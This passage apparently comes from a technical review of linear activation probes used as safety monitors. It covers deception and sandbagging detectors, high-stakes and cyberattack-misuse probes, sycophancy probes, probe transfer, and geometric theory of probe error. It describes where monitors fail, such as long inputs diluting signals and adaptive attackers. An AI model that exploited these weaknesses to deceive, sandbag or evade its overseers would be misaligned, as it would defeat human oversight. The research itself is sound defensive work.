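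The new probe's training data include questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. The researchers labelled both possible answers by whether they were factually correct, so the probe could not learn to equate obedience with truth. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data for this purpose. The score of 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. Other correlated features probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

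The results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's belief, so a probe that follows the persona's belief fails by definition.

### Choosing the components that transfer

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether a deception probe that fails on new data could have learned a better direction from its training data. They trained logistic regression probes on the Roleplaying dataset, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activations averaged over each reply. They tested the probes on sandbagging and on two insider-trading datasets, one in which the model writes a report and one in which it answers a request for confirmation.

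They first computed the principal components of the training activations, which are the directions of greatest variation, and kept the top 100. A search then selected components one at a time:

1. It tried each remaining component together with those already selected, always fitting the probe's weights on Roleplaying.
2. It kept the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset.
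3. It stopped when no component added more than 0.001.

The search selected 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the dataset, and the researchers tested the resulting probe on examples the search had not used.

| Features available to the Roleplaying probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components selected with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
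| Components selected by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

Probes trained directly on the new datasets, using the same 100 components, reached at least 0.93 on insider trading and 0.87 on sandbagging. The distinction was therefore linearly decodable from the features, and the original probe failed because it had learned features that correlate with deception only in Roleplaying.

Selecting the components with the largest weights in the Roleplaying probe did not help. Selecting those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the new dataset worked for the insider-trading report but scored below chance on sandbagging. A component can separate honest from deceptive replies in both the Roleplaying and sandbagging datasets but in opposite directions, like the polarity-sensitive direction in truth probes. Its weight from the Roleplaying probe then has the wrong sign for sandbagging.

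The search needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which a developer may not have. So for each component, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast between the two groups and rated how well that contrast should generalise, from 1 to 10. They kept the 19 components that received a 6, the highest rating given, in two runs. Using these components closed 78% of the gap to the search on the insider-trading report and 25% on sandbagging. Using the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both.

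The insider trading result is promising, but an AUROC of 0.662 on sandbagging is too low for a useful monitor. The study covers one model and one training set. On the third dataset, the ordinary probe reached 0.874, which made it hard to compare methods.

### High-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. GPT-4o generated high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote training messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. Its first attempts relied too much on particular words, so the researchers also removed examples that a word-count classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial".

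The six other datasets used to test the probes included medical records, mental-health texts, conversations with tool use and deliberately harmful prompts. The best probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as medium-sized language models that read the text. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model.

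Real traffic would probably be harder to classify than the test conversations. GPT-4o rated the test conversations from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated from 4 to 7. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes many of the similar conversations that a monitor would have to tell apart.

Hand-written examples illustrate some of the probe's errors. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could miss requests that used ethical language, such as one advocating "responsible money laundering". Its score also fell when a harmful request followed a harmless one, such as one about planning a trip to Barcelona.

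Training on examples from the setting where the probe will run can reduce these errors. Adding 32 such examples improved the average score, and with more, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. The language models did not receive the same additional training.

### A worked example: mostly false alarms

Half of the test conversations in McKenzie and colleagues' study were high-stakes. In use, the share could be much lower, and this changes what an alarm means. If a share π of conversations is high-stakes, the probe detects a share T of them, and it wrongly flags a share F of the rest, then

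share of alarms that are true = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

The table uses the probe's measured rates, T = 43% and F = 1%.

| High-stakes share of conversations | True alarms per million conversations | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 215,000 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 43,000 | 9,000 | 83% |
| 1% | 4,300 | 9,900 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 430 | 9,990 | 4% |
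| 0.01% | 43 | 9,999 | 0.4% |

AUROC is the same in every row, because it does not depend on how common each kind of conversation is.

Even if the probe detected every high-stakes conversation, 91% of its alarms would still be false when 1 in 1,000 conversations is high-stakes. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the probe miss more high-stakes conversations. Suppose the developer wants half of the alarms to be true at that base rate, and the scores of high-stakes and other conversations follow bell curves with the same spread. A probe with an AUROC of 0.91 would then miss more than 99% of the high-stakes conversations, while a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 would detect half of them.

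A second check can make a weak first filter useful. McKenzie and colleagues sent conversations with probe scores near the middle of the range to a language model and averaged the two scores. This usually gave better results than either method alone for the same amount of computation. In the example with 1,000 high-stakes conversations per million, if every alarm goes to a second classifier that clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 80% of the true ones, 344 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain. This assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to the probe's, which may not hold for hard negatives, since both could wrongly flag a harmless question about malware.

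### Cyberattack probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests closely resemble legitimate questions about defending a system and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming questions, so the researchers measured errors separately on several kinds of input.

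The training data included attacks and hard negatives (the harmless requests closest to attacks), in both short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The researchers used long inputs and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) only for testing. They set each probe's threshold on a separate collection of short attacks and harmless prompts unrelated to security. This collection contained no hard negatives, so the threshold did not account for them.

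The main comparison combines the errors into one weighted error score. On this score, the best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro instructed to classify the prompts, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing 8% of the prompts to Flash lowered the error below that of either method alone, although the error bars are wide. False alarms on prompts unrelated to security count most in the score, so a low score doesn't guarantee few false alarms on legitimate security questions.

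Long inputs were the main difficulty. Probes trained on short prompts did not generalise well to long ones, and training on long inputs raised the cost more than tenfold for similar results. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal from a short attack, while attention-weighted averages raised too many false alarms on long inputs. The researchers replaced them with two methods. One, MultiMax, takes the highest token score for each of several learned directions and adds the results. The other computes attention-weighted averages within a sliding window of 10 tokens and takes the highest average.

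As a simplified example of a window's advantage, suppose a document has 100,000 tokens whose scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises the scores of ten neighbouring tokens by 2.

| Score for the document | Threshold for a false-alarm rate of about 3% | Chance of detecting the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.006 | 3% |
| Highest single token | 5.0 | 4% |
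| Highest average of 10 tokens | 1.58 | At least 91% |

The average of all tokens rises by only 0.0002. The highest single score is also unreliable, because among 100,000 harmless tokens a few score above 4 by chance. Averaging ten tokens reduces the noise by a factor of about three without diluting the attack's signal. The example shows only why input length matters, because real scores are not independent and MultiMax improved on the earlier probes even though it picks single tokens.

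Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. They tested for false alarms partly on user traffic with personal information removed. They cite work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic that found probes promising for detecting misuse and jailbreaks with little computation. The Gemini probes do little against attackers who adapt their prompts to the monitor.

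### Three behaviours in one pipeline

The best way to build a probe seems to depend on the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio trained separate probes for deception, high-stakes conversations and sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same five combinations of training method and pooling for each behaviour. They tested each probe only on new data for its own behaviour, so the results do not show whether, for example, a deception probe can also detect sycophancy.

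| Behaviour | Best AUROC on held-out training data | New data | Best AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | Same replies, different scenarios | 0.992 |
| Deception | 1.000 | Roleplaying | 0.706 |
| High stakes | 0.996 | Real conversations with several turns | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | False claims about arithmetic | 0.879 |

Scores fell most when the new data had a different format from the training data. Logistic regression with averaging over tokens worked best for Roleplaying and high-stakes conversations, while a difference-of-means probe on the last token worked best for sycophancy.

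Bajwa and Poesio's probes scored lower than those in earlier work on Roleplaying and high-stakes conversations, which they attribute mainly to their smaller model. But McKenzie and colleagues found that model size had only a small effect, with average AUROCs of 0.887 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio's score on the high-stakes conversations in the table is about 0.2 below the earlier result, so other differences between the studies probably matter too.

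The sycophancy result also needs a stricter comparison. Sycophantic replies agree with a user's false claim, while the hard negatives, which made up 29% of the negative examples in training, agree with a true one. A probe that detected only agreement would rank the other 71% correctly and be at chance on the hard negatives, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the arithmetic data have a similar mix, the probe's 0.879 is barely better. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test the probes on the two kinds of agreement separately.

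### From a base model to its successors

Developers often replace their models, and retraining every probe takes labelled data. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works after the model is replaced. He trained logistic regressions on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each model and to a distilled version, made by fine-tuning the base model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

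The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a person?", with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". On the base models, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.878 to 0.931. On the successor models, the AUROCs changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

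The transfer worked even though the difference between the average harmful and harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. If each class is a round cloud of points, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes, which would be 82% to 86% for the distilled models. The probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to their weights and did not affect their scores. The two classes were also slightly easier to separate in the successors, which offset some of the loss.

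Hard negatives, the OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are labeled safe, remained a problem in every model. At their default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts, compared with 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts and at most 3% of everyday instructions. A text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.640 on OR-Bench, and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, so in the weakest case the activations added little information beyond the text.

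Harmless prompts that sound dangerous can produce most of a probe's false alarms, even when they are rare. Suppose 1% of a million conversations are harmless but sound dangerous, and a probe flags 30% of these and 0.1% of the other harmless ones. The first group produces 3,000 false alarms and the second about 990. Testing the probe only on everyday instructions would therefore miss about three quarters of the false alarms.

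Thresholds also transferred less well than rankings. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts. AUROC does not change when all scores rise together, so it can stay almost constant while false alarms increase. Moving between datasets caused probes to miss harmful prompts instead. A threshold that Tsatsos set to detect 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest detected only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

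## Predicting a probe's success from the shape of the features

Researchers found which distinctions the safety probes missed by testing the probes on labelled examples. Predicting these failures from a measurement of the features would save much of this work. On familiar data, one theory predicts the error of a difference-of-means probe well from a few properties of the two classes, although measuring those properties also requires labels. Simpler measures, such as the ratio of between-class to within-class distances, can make a distinction seem absent from the features even when a linear probe could detect it perfectly.

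### A formula for the error

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, derived the error of a difference-of-means probe trained on n examples of each of two classes, a and b. The probe misclassifies a new example of class a with a probability of about 1 − Φ(SNR), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function and

SNR = ½ · [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/n] / √(1/(nD) + V_b/n + V_a).

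The symbols stand for measurable properties of the features:

- R_a² and R_b² are the average squared distances of examples from their own class average. S is the squared distance between the two averages, divided by R_a².
- D is the effective number of dimensions that class a fills. If its variances along its main directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …). Four equal variances give D = 4, while variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06.
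- V_a and V_b measure how far the spread within each class overlaps with the line between the averages. Each is S times the share of that class's variance that lies along this line.

The table applies the formula to three invented pairs of classes with equal spread and D = 35, about the value that Sorscher and colleagues measured for concepts in ResNet-50.

| Pair | S | Share of variance along the line | 1 example per class | 5 examples | No limit |
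|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | 1 | 2% | 97% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| Close together | 0.25 | 2% | 74% | 88% | 96% |
| Close together, more overlap | 0.25 | 10% | 67% | 75% | 79% |

The two close pairs have the same distance between averages, and their accuracies are similar with one labeled example per class. Adding labeled examples helps the pair with little overlap much more. The terms divided by n shrink toward zero as n grows, but V_a remains because new examples still vary along the line between the averages.

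The 79% ceiling applies only to the difference-of-means probe. A support vector machine also accounts for the spread around the averages, so it can tilt its boundary to rely less on noisy directions. Sorscher and colleagues found that the two methods were about equally accurate on ResNet-50 features up to roughly eight examples per class, and that the support vector machine was more accurate beyond that.

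A high dimensionality D helps when examples are few. The estimated class averages contain random errors, and a new example deviates from its own class average. In many dimensions, these errors and deviations seldom line up, so they interfere less with comparing the example to the averages.

The term (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/n makes the probe err more often on one class than the other. A single example of a highly varied class tends to lie far from other members of that class, so new members may be closer to the example of the other class. With one training image of each flower, the probe recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. Averaging more examples shrinks this bias toward zero.

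Kishida's course project, *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, lists the smaller terms that the formula omits, including one for noise directions that the two classes share. With that term restored, the formula gives essentially the same result as the earlier sample-size calculation for a probe with equal noise in all directions. The term could matter for fine distinctions, such as between two gull species whose photographs vary in pose and background in much the same way.

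### How well the formula matches measured errors

Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on a ResNet-50 that had learned 1,000 ImageNet concepts. They chose 1,000 new concepts from a larger version of ImageNet and trained a probe on every pair. Average accuracy was 92.0% with one training image per concept and 98.6% with five. They then calculated the expected error from the measured geometry of each pair, and the measured errors lie close to the predicted curve in their plots. One plot compares the laughing gull with all 999 other concepts, from similar ones such as the black-backed gull to unrelated ones such as pepperoni pizza.

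Most of these pairs involve broad distinctions, so the high average accuracy is weak evidence of how well probes separate similar species. The match between predicted and measured errors is more informative because it holds for both easy and hard pairs.

The formula also fitted the accuracy of probes on recordings from 168 neurons in a macaque's inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. With five examples per concept, these probes averaged 84% accuracy on 64 artificial objects, compared with 93% for ResNet-50 on the same images.

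These results show that the four kinds of measurement are enough to explain the error, but they require labelled examples of both classes. Someone with enough labels to measure the geometry accurately could usually train and test a probe instead. The formula is more useful for judging whether more labels would help. If most of the expected error comes from V_a, collecting more examples for the same difference-of-means probe is a waste of effort, and a different linear probe may do better.

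Measuring S from a small sample also exaggerates it. Errors in the two estimated averages push them apart, which adds about 2/n to S when the classes have equal spread and n examples each. For the close pairs in the table, five examples per class would give about 0.65 instead of 0.25. A researcher can subtract the expected excess, but the corrected estimate is still noisy.

The theory also covers compressed features. If a probe uses only M randomly chosen features, or M random combinations of features, the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of √(1 + D/M). With D = 35 and M = 200, the ratio is 92% of its original value. This loss hardly affects accuracy on an easy pair, but it can lower accuracy by one or two percentage points on a pair near the limit of detection.

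No single part of the formula explains every difference in accuracy. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) applied the theory to brain scans. Differences in accuracy between areas of human visual cortex came mainly from the distance between class averages, while those across most layers of artificial networks came mainly from the number of dimensions. Ranking layers by only one of these properties could therefore lead to probing the wrong layer.

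The number of labelled examples also affects which properties of the features matter most. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) analyses linear readouts of several related variables. A strong total signal matters most when there are few examples, but with many examples it is most important that the variables are separate from one another and from the noise, because overlap causes errors that more training data can't remove.

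### Capacity and the number of separable classes

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky developed an earlier theory that measures how many classes a layer can keep linearly separable. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) explain it in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*. Take P classes in a layer with N features, and assign each whole class at random to one of two groups. If P is less than αN, a flat boundary can almost always separate the groups with every example on the correct side. If P is greater than αN, it almost never can. The number α is the layer's capacity. When the classes fill many dimensions, it is approximately

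α = (1 + 1/R²) / D.

Here R is the size of a class relative to the distance between class centres, and D is the class's number of dimensions. Both depend mainly on the points that constrain the boundary, so they differ from R and D in the few-shot formula. In a layer with 2,048 features, classes with D = 20 and R = 1 have a capacity of 0.1, enough for about 205 classes. Halving R raises the capacity to 0.25, enough for 512 classes.

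High dimensionality lowers capacity but improves few-shot accuracy. The effects differ because capacity requires every possible example to fall on the correct side of the boundary, and a class that extends in more directions can cross it in more ways. The few-shot theory allows errors and predicts how often they occur.

Capacity poorly predicts how well a particular probe will work, because it describes random groupings of many classes. A probe on a high-capacity layer may still confuse two gull species. Li and colleagues also note that capacity does not directly predict accuracy on held-out examples. They suggest the margin, the distance between the classes and the best boundary, as a better guide. In ResNets, the margin rose about sevenfold from the raw pixels to the last feature layer.

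Chun and colleagues adapted capacity to two labels to study language models evaluating true-or-false expressions. They estimated N*, the smallest number of random dimensions in which the activations for "true" and "false" remain linearly separable, and defined capacity as 2/N*. The measure has no settings to tune and needs no trained classifier.

In Ministral 3 8B, a reasoning model, capacity for a value fell almost to the level of random labels once the model had computed it, but linear probes stayed over 90% accurate during the next two sub-expressions. Low capacity would therefore have wrongly predicted that the probes would fail. The two measures can disagree because capacity depends on random subspaces, while a probe can use the one direction that separates the labels.

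Capacity was more closely related to the model's own errors. When Chun and colleagues had the model hide its written logic, sub-expressions it got wrong more often had lower capacity. Part of this link is unavoidable, because if the model calculates the wrong value, its activations are less likely to separate according to the right one.

The rise and fall in capacity also appeared in two other models and in a task about whether applicants meet financial criteria. These tests support the idea that it shows when a model prepares a value for use, but they do not test whether it predicts which fine distinctions a probe will miss.

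### Distance ratios for academic topics and hate speech

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) propose checking whether a model separates two concepts before deploying it on them. They ran 100 sentences per class through GPT-OSS-20B and BERT, an older language model with 340 million parameters, and averaged the last-layer activations for each sentence. They divided the average distance between sentences from different classes by the average distance between sentences from the same class. A ratio of 1 means the classes are no further apart than the sentences within them.

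The study compared three pairs of classes: computer science and Shakespeare, information security and the theory of computation, and hateful and non-hateful tweets. It also used covariance matrices to measure how much the two classes in each pair differ in the shape of their spread. A score of 0 means the matrices are identical.

| Pair | Distance ratio, GPT-OSS-20B | Distance ratio, BERT | Covariance difference, GPT-OSS-20B | Covariance difference, BERT |
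|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant topics | 1.406 | 1.487 | 1.238 | 1.267 |
| Related topics | 1.358 | 1.505 | 1.268 | 1.195 |
| Hateful and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 | 0.416 | 0.492 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation weakens as concepts become harder for people to distinguish. The tweets fit this, but the two academic pairs don't show a consistent order. BERT has a higher distance ratio for the related topics than for the distant ones, although the researchers describe the ratios as dropping slightly. The covariance difference has the expected order in BERT and the reverse order in GPT-OSS-20B.

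The comparison with tweets also varies more than the concept. Lines from Shakespeare differ from computer-science definitions in vocabulary, period and style, all of which can increase the distance ratio. Ponde and colleagues took all the tweets from one collection about the 2020 US election to avoid differences in style within the pair. This choice makes the tweets harder to separate than the academic texts for reasons unrelated to how clear the concepts are.

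In a label-shuffling test, the covariance difference for tweets was greater than chance in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025) but not clearly so in BERT (p = 0.130). Adding an instruction to classify each text as hateful or not did not increase the separation. Ponde and colleagues did not train a probe on any of the pairs, so they could not test whether the ratio predicts accuracy. They acknowledge that a lack of separation doesn't make classification impossible.

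### A worked example: a ratio near 1 and a perfect boundary

Suppose each example has two features, x and y. In both classes, x varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 10, while y is always 1 in class A and −1 in class B. The boundary y = 0 separates the classes perfectly.

Two examples from the same class differ only in x, and the average squared distance between them is 2 × 10² = 200. Two examples from different classes also differ by 2 in y, so their average squared distance is 200 + 2² = 204. The ratio is 1.02, or 1.01 if the researcher takes square roots before dividing.

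The covariance matrices are identical, so the covariance measure shows no difference either. Reducing the features to their main direction of variation would leave only x and discard the distinction. Ponde and colleagues reduced the activations to 50 main directions before comparing covariances and to three for their plots. These reductions could hide a distinction in the same way.

With 100 examples of each class, a support vector machine finds the boundary y = 0 exactly, but a difference-of-means probe averages only about 64% accuracy. A small chance difference between the two classes' average x values tilts the probe's direction, and x varies so much that even a slight tilt causes many errors.

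For vectors of equal length, the cosine distance that Ponde and colleagues report is proportional to squared Euclidean distance. If the classes also have equal spread, the distance ratio is 1 + S/2, so it measures S but none of the other properties in the few-shot formula. A ratio of 1.012 corresponds to S = 0.024.

With that value of S and unlimited examples, the formula gives a difference-of-means probe an accuracy of 64% if 5% of the variance lies along the line between the averages, and 99.3% if only 0.1% does. The hate-speech ratio is therefore compatible with both a weak probe and an almost perfect one. It may even reflect no difference between the classes, because two identical classes of 100 sentences each would produce a ratio of 1.01 if the code counts each sentence's zero distance to itself in the within-class average.

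### From image features to language models

Image networks would be convenient for studying which distinctions are hard for probes, because labelled photographs are plentiful. Sorscher and colleagues found that the same pairs of concepts tended to be hard for different image networks, although older designs agreed less with the others. Results on one image network can therefore partly indicate which pairs will be hard for another. Probes on macaque neurons showed a similar pattern of errors.

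They also used word vectors to classify photographs of new concepts. Using the names and photographs of 1,000 familiar concepts, they fitted a rotation, shift and change of scale that mapped word vectors onto image features. They then mapped the names of new concepts and used the resulting vectors in place of class averages. This classified photographs from pairs of new concepts with 93.4% accuracy, slightly better than using one labelled photograph of each concept.

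Li and colleagues take this as a sign that training on images and training on text produce similar fine-grained structure. If so, two concepts that lie close together in image features might also be hard to separate in a language model. But the word vectors came from a simple model of which words occur together, and Nava and Wyart found much weaker concept hierarchies in the middle layers of language models than in word vectors. Many distinctions that language-model probes must make, such as between a lie and an honest mistake, also have no obvious counterpart in photographs.

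None of these studies used results on image features to predict failures of language-model probes. Ponde and colleagues measured both image networks and language models, but on different concepts. A direct test would choose pairs of concepts that appear in both photographs and text, rank the pairs by probe error in an image network, and check whether the ranking holds in a language model.

### Familiar data and new data

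The few-shot formula predicts errors on new examples from the same source as those used to measure the geometry. In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) applied the formula to abstract rules instead of objects. Each input was a row of three pictures that followed one of 40 rules, such as "the shape stays constant". Four networks learned 35 of the rules. For the other five, the researchers tested whether a row's features were closer to those of a row with the same rule than to those of a row with a different rule.

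The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones in all four networks. However, Shang and colleagues based the predictions on geometry measured on the five new rules themselves, not on the familiar rules. Performance on the familiar rules would have been a misleading guide. The networks made far fewer errors on arithmetic rules than on logical rules among those they had learned, but three of the four had the most difficulty with arithmetic among the new rules.

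Training also increased the distance between new rules relative to their spread in all four networks. The number of dimensions rose in three networks but fell in the one that generalised best. Shang and colleagues attribute this trade-off to compression, which confines the features of new rules to the few directions that mattered most for the learned ones. Fine distinctions outside those directions could become harder to detect, even though average performance improved.

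A probe that meets new data keeps its old direction and threshold, so its accuracy depends on where the new examples fall relative to the old class averages. Sorscher and colleagues derived a formula for class averages obtained from words, and the same algebra applies to averages learned on older data. Let y_a and y_b be the old averages, x_a the average of class a in the new data, and σ its standard deviation along the line between y_a and y_b. The accuracy on class a is then about Φ(SNR), with

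SNR = (‖x_a − y_b‖² − ‖x_a − y_a‖²) / (2σ‖y_a − y_b‖).

Suppose the old averages on a single feature are 1 for class a and −1 for the other class, and σ is 0.5. If class a's average stays at 1, the probe classifies 98% of class a's examples correctly. This accuracy falls to 69% if the average moves to 0.25, and to 31% if it moves to −0.25.

Calculating this requires labelled data, because a researcher has to know which examples belong to class a. For example, the truth probe trained only on affirmative sentences was 24% accurate on negated ones. If the labels had been swapped, its accuracy would have been 76%, but its scores would have been the same.

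Measures of unlabelled features can show that the data have changed. Ponde and colleagues averaged an image network's activations for photographs of Indian roads and measured how far other photographs differed from that average. Photographs of Turkish roads differed more than held-out photographs of Indian roads. But when the average came from photographs of sleeping cats, photographs of standing cats differed from it no more than other photographs of sleeping cats did. Neither test measured whether a classifier made more errors, and the result for cats doesn't show that a linear probe would fail to distinguish the poses.

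A small labelled sample from the new setting is more informative. Checking an existing probe requires far fewer labels than training one, because it only involves estimating the class averages along one direction. In the example with σ = 0.5, 16 labelled examples of class a give its new average with a standard error of 0.125, which is enough to distinguish a harmless shift from one that reduces accuracy to 69%. The sample has to include the hard negatives that the probe will be used on, or it will overstate the probe's accuracy.
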